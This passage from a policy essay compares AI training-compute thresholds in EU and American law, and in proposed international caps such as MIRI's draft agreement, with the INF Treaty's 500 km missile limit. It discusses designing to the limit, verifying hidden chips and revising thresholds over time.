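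Companies can also be compared by revenue. Any effect of the American state laws should be stronger among companies with revenues above $500 million, which face more extensive duties. But smaller companies can rarely afford training runs near the compute threshold, so there are few models to compare.

Internal documents would be more direct evidence of motive. A developer sets a compute budget before a large run and usually records later changes. If it planned to use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and cut the figure to 9.8 × 10^24 after legal advice, while still having the money and chips for the larger run, it almost certainly did so to stay under the limit. If the plan had always been for 9.8 × 10^24, the motive would be harder to determine, because the developer might have considered the law from the start.

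The best chance for a test may come if the European Commission changes the compute threshold. If it raised the threshold to 10^26 and developers had been holding models just below 10^25, the cluster there should disappear as they began new training runs, and another might form below 10^26. Other possible causes of a cluster, such as budgets, chip shortages and efficient design, would not all shift to the new threshold at once. Researchers would need to start collecting training compute totals before the change to show that the cluster had moved.

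## Where the missile comparison holds and where it fails

Until someone collects such data, the prediction that AI developers will stop just below compute thresholds rests partly on comparisons with other limits, such as the INF Treaty's. Stated as an argument, the comparison with the Follow-on-to-Lance (FOTL) has four premises:

1. A rule begins to apply at an exact figure.
2. Some designers want more than the figure allows.
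3. They can control where their product falls, and they know how the rule measures it.
4. A product just below the figure is nearly as useful, and nearly as dangerous, as one just above it.

If all four are true, designers will build just below the limit, and the rule will leave out products that it had as much reason to cover.

### What missiles and models have in common

FOTL's planners wanted as much range as the treaty allowed. Officials told reporters that the missile's range would approach 300 miles, the most permitted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NATO Puts Off New Missiles in Bow to Bonn*. AI developers face equally exact figures, and some will want a little more compute than a threshold allows.

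The INF Treaty's test-flight rule and the EU's 30 percent margin for compute estimates also both leave room in how the limit is measured. A rule's wording can leave room too, and *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, by Lamberth and Scharre, gives an example. Before the First World War, states banned only poison gas released by projectiles. Germany's first large chlorine attack, at Ypres, was technically allowed because the gas came from canisters.

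The INF Treaty increased demand for the longest-range missile it still allowed, because it removed the Pershing II. The military need behind that demand may have been weak. *The INF Treaty* (Anderson and Nelson, 2019) reports that American commanders in Europe were generally satisfied with their nuclear forces before the Pershing IIs arrived. A Pentagon official who took part in the alliance's discussions never heard anyone mention a target for the new missiles other than Soviet territory. But once planners had assigned targets to the missiles, removing them meant that other weapons were needed to cover those targets.

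AI laws have not created such a gap, because they have not taken any model away from its developer. They could still shift developers' effort towards improvements that training compute does not measure, such as letting a model reason for longer, as Daley notes in *Proving the Negative* (2026).

### Where the comparison breaks down

The INF Treaty's limit was a cap, while the AI thresholds in force trigger obligations. A developer has much reason to stay below one only if it would otherwise go slightly over. The leading companies want far more compute than that, because they compete by training the most capable models. Once over the EU's threshold, they have no reason to stay close to it, since a run of 10^27 FLOP puts a model in the same tier as a run of 1.1 × 10^25.

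Range is also a property of the finished weapon and determines which targets it can hit, whereas training compute is an input. A closer equivalent for missiles would be a limit on fuel weight. Engineers could have obeyed that limit and still increased the range with a better fuel or a lighter casing, much as AI developers use better data and methods to train more capable models with the same compute. In this respect, the missile comparison makes compute thresholds look more robust than they are.

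One good reason to regulate the input anyway is that a rule that applies only to finished models may come too late if a model turns out to be dangerous. Inspectors under the INF Treaty could confirm that the other side had destroyed its missiles, but nobody can confirm that a developer has deleted every copy of a model. *The Closing Window* notes that the leading open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A model that took 10,000 chips to train may run on a few.

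A missile built to fly 499 km will have the same range next year, but the same number of training operations will produce a more capable model as methods improve. Daley warns that a training run could therefore comply with a compute limit and still produce what the limit was meant to prevent.

The United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's compliance. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how each side declared its missiles and bases, and the other verified the declarations with satellites, on-site inspections and radar that tracked test flights. The paper counts the INF system among those with no known major failures, although the United States took years to establish what Russia's 9M729 missile was. AI companies calculate their own compute totals, and their rivals cannot count a training run's operations from outside. A company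 could therefore get under a threshold on paper more easily than a missile designer could.

### Whether FOTL defeated the treaty's purpose

A product just under a limit shows that the rule has failed only if it does what the rule was meant to prevent. Soviet leaders feared that the Pershing II, which could fly about 1,800 km, could destroy their command centres in a surprise attack. FOTL would have had a range of 450 km and could not have reached the Soviet Union from West Germany, because even the nearest Soviet territory, around Kaliningrad, was more than 500 km away.

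NATO's European members had cared about the same difference. Anderson and Nelson report that in the late 1970s the United States offered them new short-range nuclear weapons, and that they refused because they wanted missiles that could hit the Soviet Union itself and not just its allies. Judged by whether missiles could reach the Soviet Union, the 500 km limit worked.

Many West Germans judged the treaty by whether it reduced the nuclear danger in Germany, and to them a new missile with nearly four times Lance's range looked like a reversal. The Heritage Foundation's *America's Stake in the NATO Nuclear Debate* observed that all the German parties blamed the United States for a treaty that left only short-range nuclear weapons on German soil. The New York Review of Books reported that Chancellor Kohl even refused to rule out eliminating short-range missiles.

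The Soviet complaint had a firmer basis in the treaty, which had made Moscow destroy the Oka, whose declared range was shorter than the range NATO planned for FOTL. The Americans replied by citing how the two sides had agreed to count the Oka, which answered the legal point but not the charge of unfairness. Even so, the plan caused more controversy within NATO than between East and West, according to *Will NATO settle for Kohl cuts*, an article from Cornell University. FOTL left the treaty's main achievement intact but went against what many people had expected the treaty to lead to.

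Whether a developer can defeat an AI law by staying under its compute threshold depends on the threshold's purpose. If lawmakers want to cover the most advanced current models, as California's did, a developer that trains with 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP while the leaders use more than 10^26 has not defeated the law. If they want to cover every model that could help someone make a biological weapon, the threshold fails as soon as a model below it can do so, however far ahead the leaders are.

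### Proposals for an international cap

The missile comparison is closest for an international ban on training above a fixed amount of compute, which no country has adopted. Such a ban would be a true cap, and governments would have to verify compliance in one another's territory. Miotti and Wasil drafted such a treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), with a limit of 10^21 FLOP. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists other proposals with limits of 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, the highest of which is 10,000 times Miotti and Wasil's limit.

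Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote out a much fuller example, article by article. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, and they think that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, could cause human extinction. Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would prevent anyone from building it until they could do so safely. The draft treats training runs as follows:

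| Training run | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Other runs above 10^22 FLOP | Reported in advance; needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site; approved techniques only |
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |

The separate limit of 10^23 exists because 50 to 100 models had already passed 10^24 by mid-2025. Developers had released the weights of many of these models, so nobody could stop people from using them, but governments could still stop large modifications.

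MIRI explained its choice of 10^24 FLOP in a post on LessWrong. Its researchers would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can know a model's capabilities until after it is trained, or how much compute a superintelligence would take. They compare this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake hard. They also expected the agreement to take one or two years to come into force, by which time better methods would make a run of that size more productive. They therefore set the limit a little below the compute used for strong 2025 models such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. A run at the limit would cost around a million dollars. They admit they are gambling that 10^24 FLOP would not be enough to build a superintelligence with the methods available when the agreement starts.

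One reader of the post objected that politicians may dismiss the limit as extreme, because it is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. This is a weak objection to the reasoning, since the EU and California thresholds only trigger duties and a ban serves a different purpose. Another reader's objection is harder to answer. If 10^20 FLOP were enough to train a superintelligence, which the reader thought possible, one H100 could do it in little more than a day. No government could enforce a limit that low, so the reader wanted a plan that did not depend on enforcing one.

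A cap on compute also cannot stop progress by itself, as Finke points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). Scher and colleagues agree, so their draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. They call such restrictions controversial and normally a bad idea, but see no alternative.

### Rules against designing to the limit

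The draft restricts research on training methods "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds", and it forbids countries from splitting up groups of chips so that each part escapes monitoring. The INF Treaty had no such rule for new missiles below 500 km. If it had, the West German ministry's advice to use the full permitted range might have been evidence of a violation.

The international ban on blinding lasers is a precedent for basing a ban on a designer's purpose. It covers lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness and sets no limit on their power. Lamberth and Scharre consider it successful so far. Purpose is much harder to judge in AI research, since developers also save compute for commercial reasons. The draft restricts large efficiency gains whatever the motive, so nobody has to judge purpose, but this also prohibits much ordinary research.

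The wording still has one gap, because the limits apply to each training run and the articles on training give no rule for adding runs together. A developer could propose ten further training runs of 9.9 × 10^22 FLOP each on the same old model. Each run would need approval from inspectors, who could refuse it, so the gap matters less than it would in a law that relied on companies' own reports.

### Finding hidden chips

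To enforce the cap, the coalition would require all groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in declared facilities. Inspectors would have continuous access to these facilities, and the coalition could call for up to 20 inspections a year of suspected secret sites in each country. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected.

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, working at 50 percent utilisation with 8-bit numbers, would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Larger hidden sites would take much less time. This table extends their calculation and adds their view of how hard each site would be to find:

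| H100s at the site | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Difficulty of finding the site |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | about 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | about 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | about 4 months | May be quite difficult |
| 16 | about 2 years | Difficult |

A secret site with 1,000 chips could therefore break the cap in under two weeks, and nobody is sure that governments could find it. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposed agreements in *How to Catch a GPU* and reach a similar conclusion. They think monitoring declared sites and tracking new chips would remain workable even with a low limit, because TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips and inspectors could follow each one from the factory. As the limit fell, finding chips that people already own would become impractical first. Satellites reliably detect data centres that draw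 more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Epoch AI searched public sources for large sites only, and located the buildings that house about 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Intelligence agencies could presumably find more.

Nuclear inspectors have had the same difficulty. Baker explains that under the early system for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, inspectors concentrated on the sites that countries declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. After Iraq came close to building a weapon despite inspections, governments strengthened the system considerably. Koopmanschap and Barten find that the AI proposals have the same imbalance, with more measures for declared sites than for hidden ones.

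Baker is cautiously optimistic. Nearly all countries agreed to disclose their nuclear energy sites, and the two superpowers even disclosed the locations of nuclear weapon bases, so countries might also agree to disclose where their data centres are. Strong inspection systems also grew out of weaker ones. The superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles under the INF Treaty before they accepted them for long-range missiles. Baker therefore recommends starting with an incomplete system for AI and developing ways to check chips without exposing the data on them. Scher and colleagues think secure monitoring devices on chips are two to five years away, and they would rely on inspectors until then.

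Daley is less hopeful about secrecy. An inspector who checks a data centre's compute could also learn how fast a country can mobilise its chips and which sites it uses for military work. A government that fears this will restrict access, making its rival less certain and likely to demand more. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, which were the kind that needed inspections. Daley wants AI monitoring to reveal whether a country has complied and as little else as possible, but concedes that nobody has shown this can work against a hostile state.

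### Changing the limit

The INF Treaty could not adapt as circumstances changed. It had no expiry date, but its inspections ended in May 2001, after 13 years. Anderson and Nelson write that it had no regular review conference and no procedure for accounting for new technology. A joint commission could discuss disputes, but it met only on request. The United States did not call it to discuss the 9M729 until November 2016, more than three years after first confronting Russia about it.

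Meanwhile, by 2017 six countries outside the treaty had ballistic missiles with ranges above 1,000 km, which it would have banned. Russia and the United States had invited other countries to join in 2007, but China and others were not interested. Obeying the limit had become a greater disadvantage, even though 500 km still meant the same thing. Anderson and Nelson think that the treaty's rigidity may have helped to end it, though they also say that Russian hostility would probably have endangered it anyway. A power to revise the range would not have solved the problem of countries staying outside the treaty. A compute cap would face the same problem, and its figure would also need regular changes.

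Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, the training limit would have to drop from 10^24 to about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP within two years to stay equally strict, and the largest group of chips allowed to go unmonitored would have to shrink from 16 H100s to fewer than two. The research restrictions are meant to slow the fall in required compute. The coalition's technical staff would also test models trained below the limit to check whether it was still low enough.

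The head of the technical body could change the limit at once if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council, which would begin with only the United States and China as members, approved it unanimously. A conference would review the whole agreement every three years.

Governments would also need a way to raise the limit if AI became safer. In a survey of precedents, Finke found no arms control or environmental treaty that set fixed conditions for ending the agreement. Finke recommends a fixed initial period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for raising the limit. Any country that wanted to withdraw would have to give four months' notice, compared with six under the INF Treaty. The fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months, so the remaining members would have some time to respond.

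Requiring unanimity would make the cap harder to raise, as Scher and colleagues intend. But it would also let either country block a reduction, and a cap that stayed at 10^24 would become looser every year as methods improved. When the INF Treaty's members disagreed, the 500 km limit stayed as strict as before, whereas deadlock over a compute cap would favour whichever country wanted more capable models.
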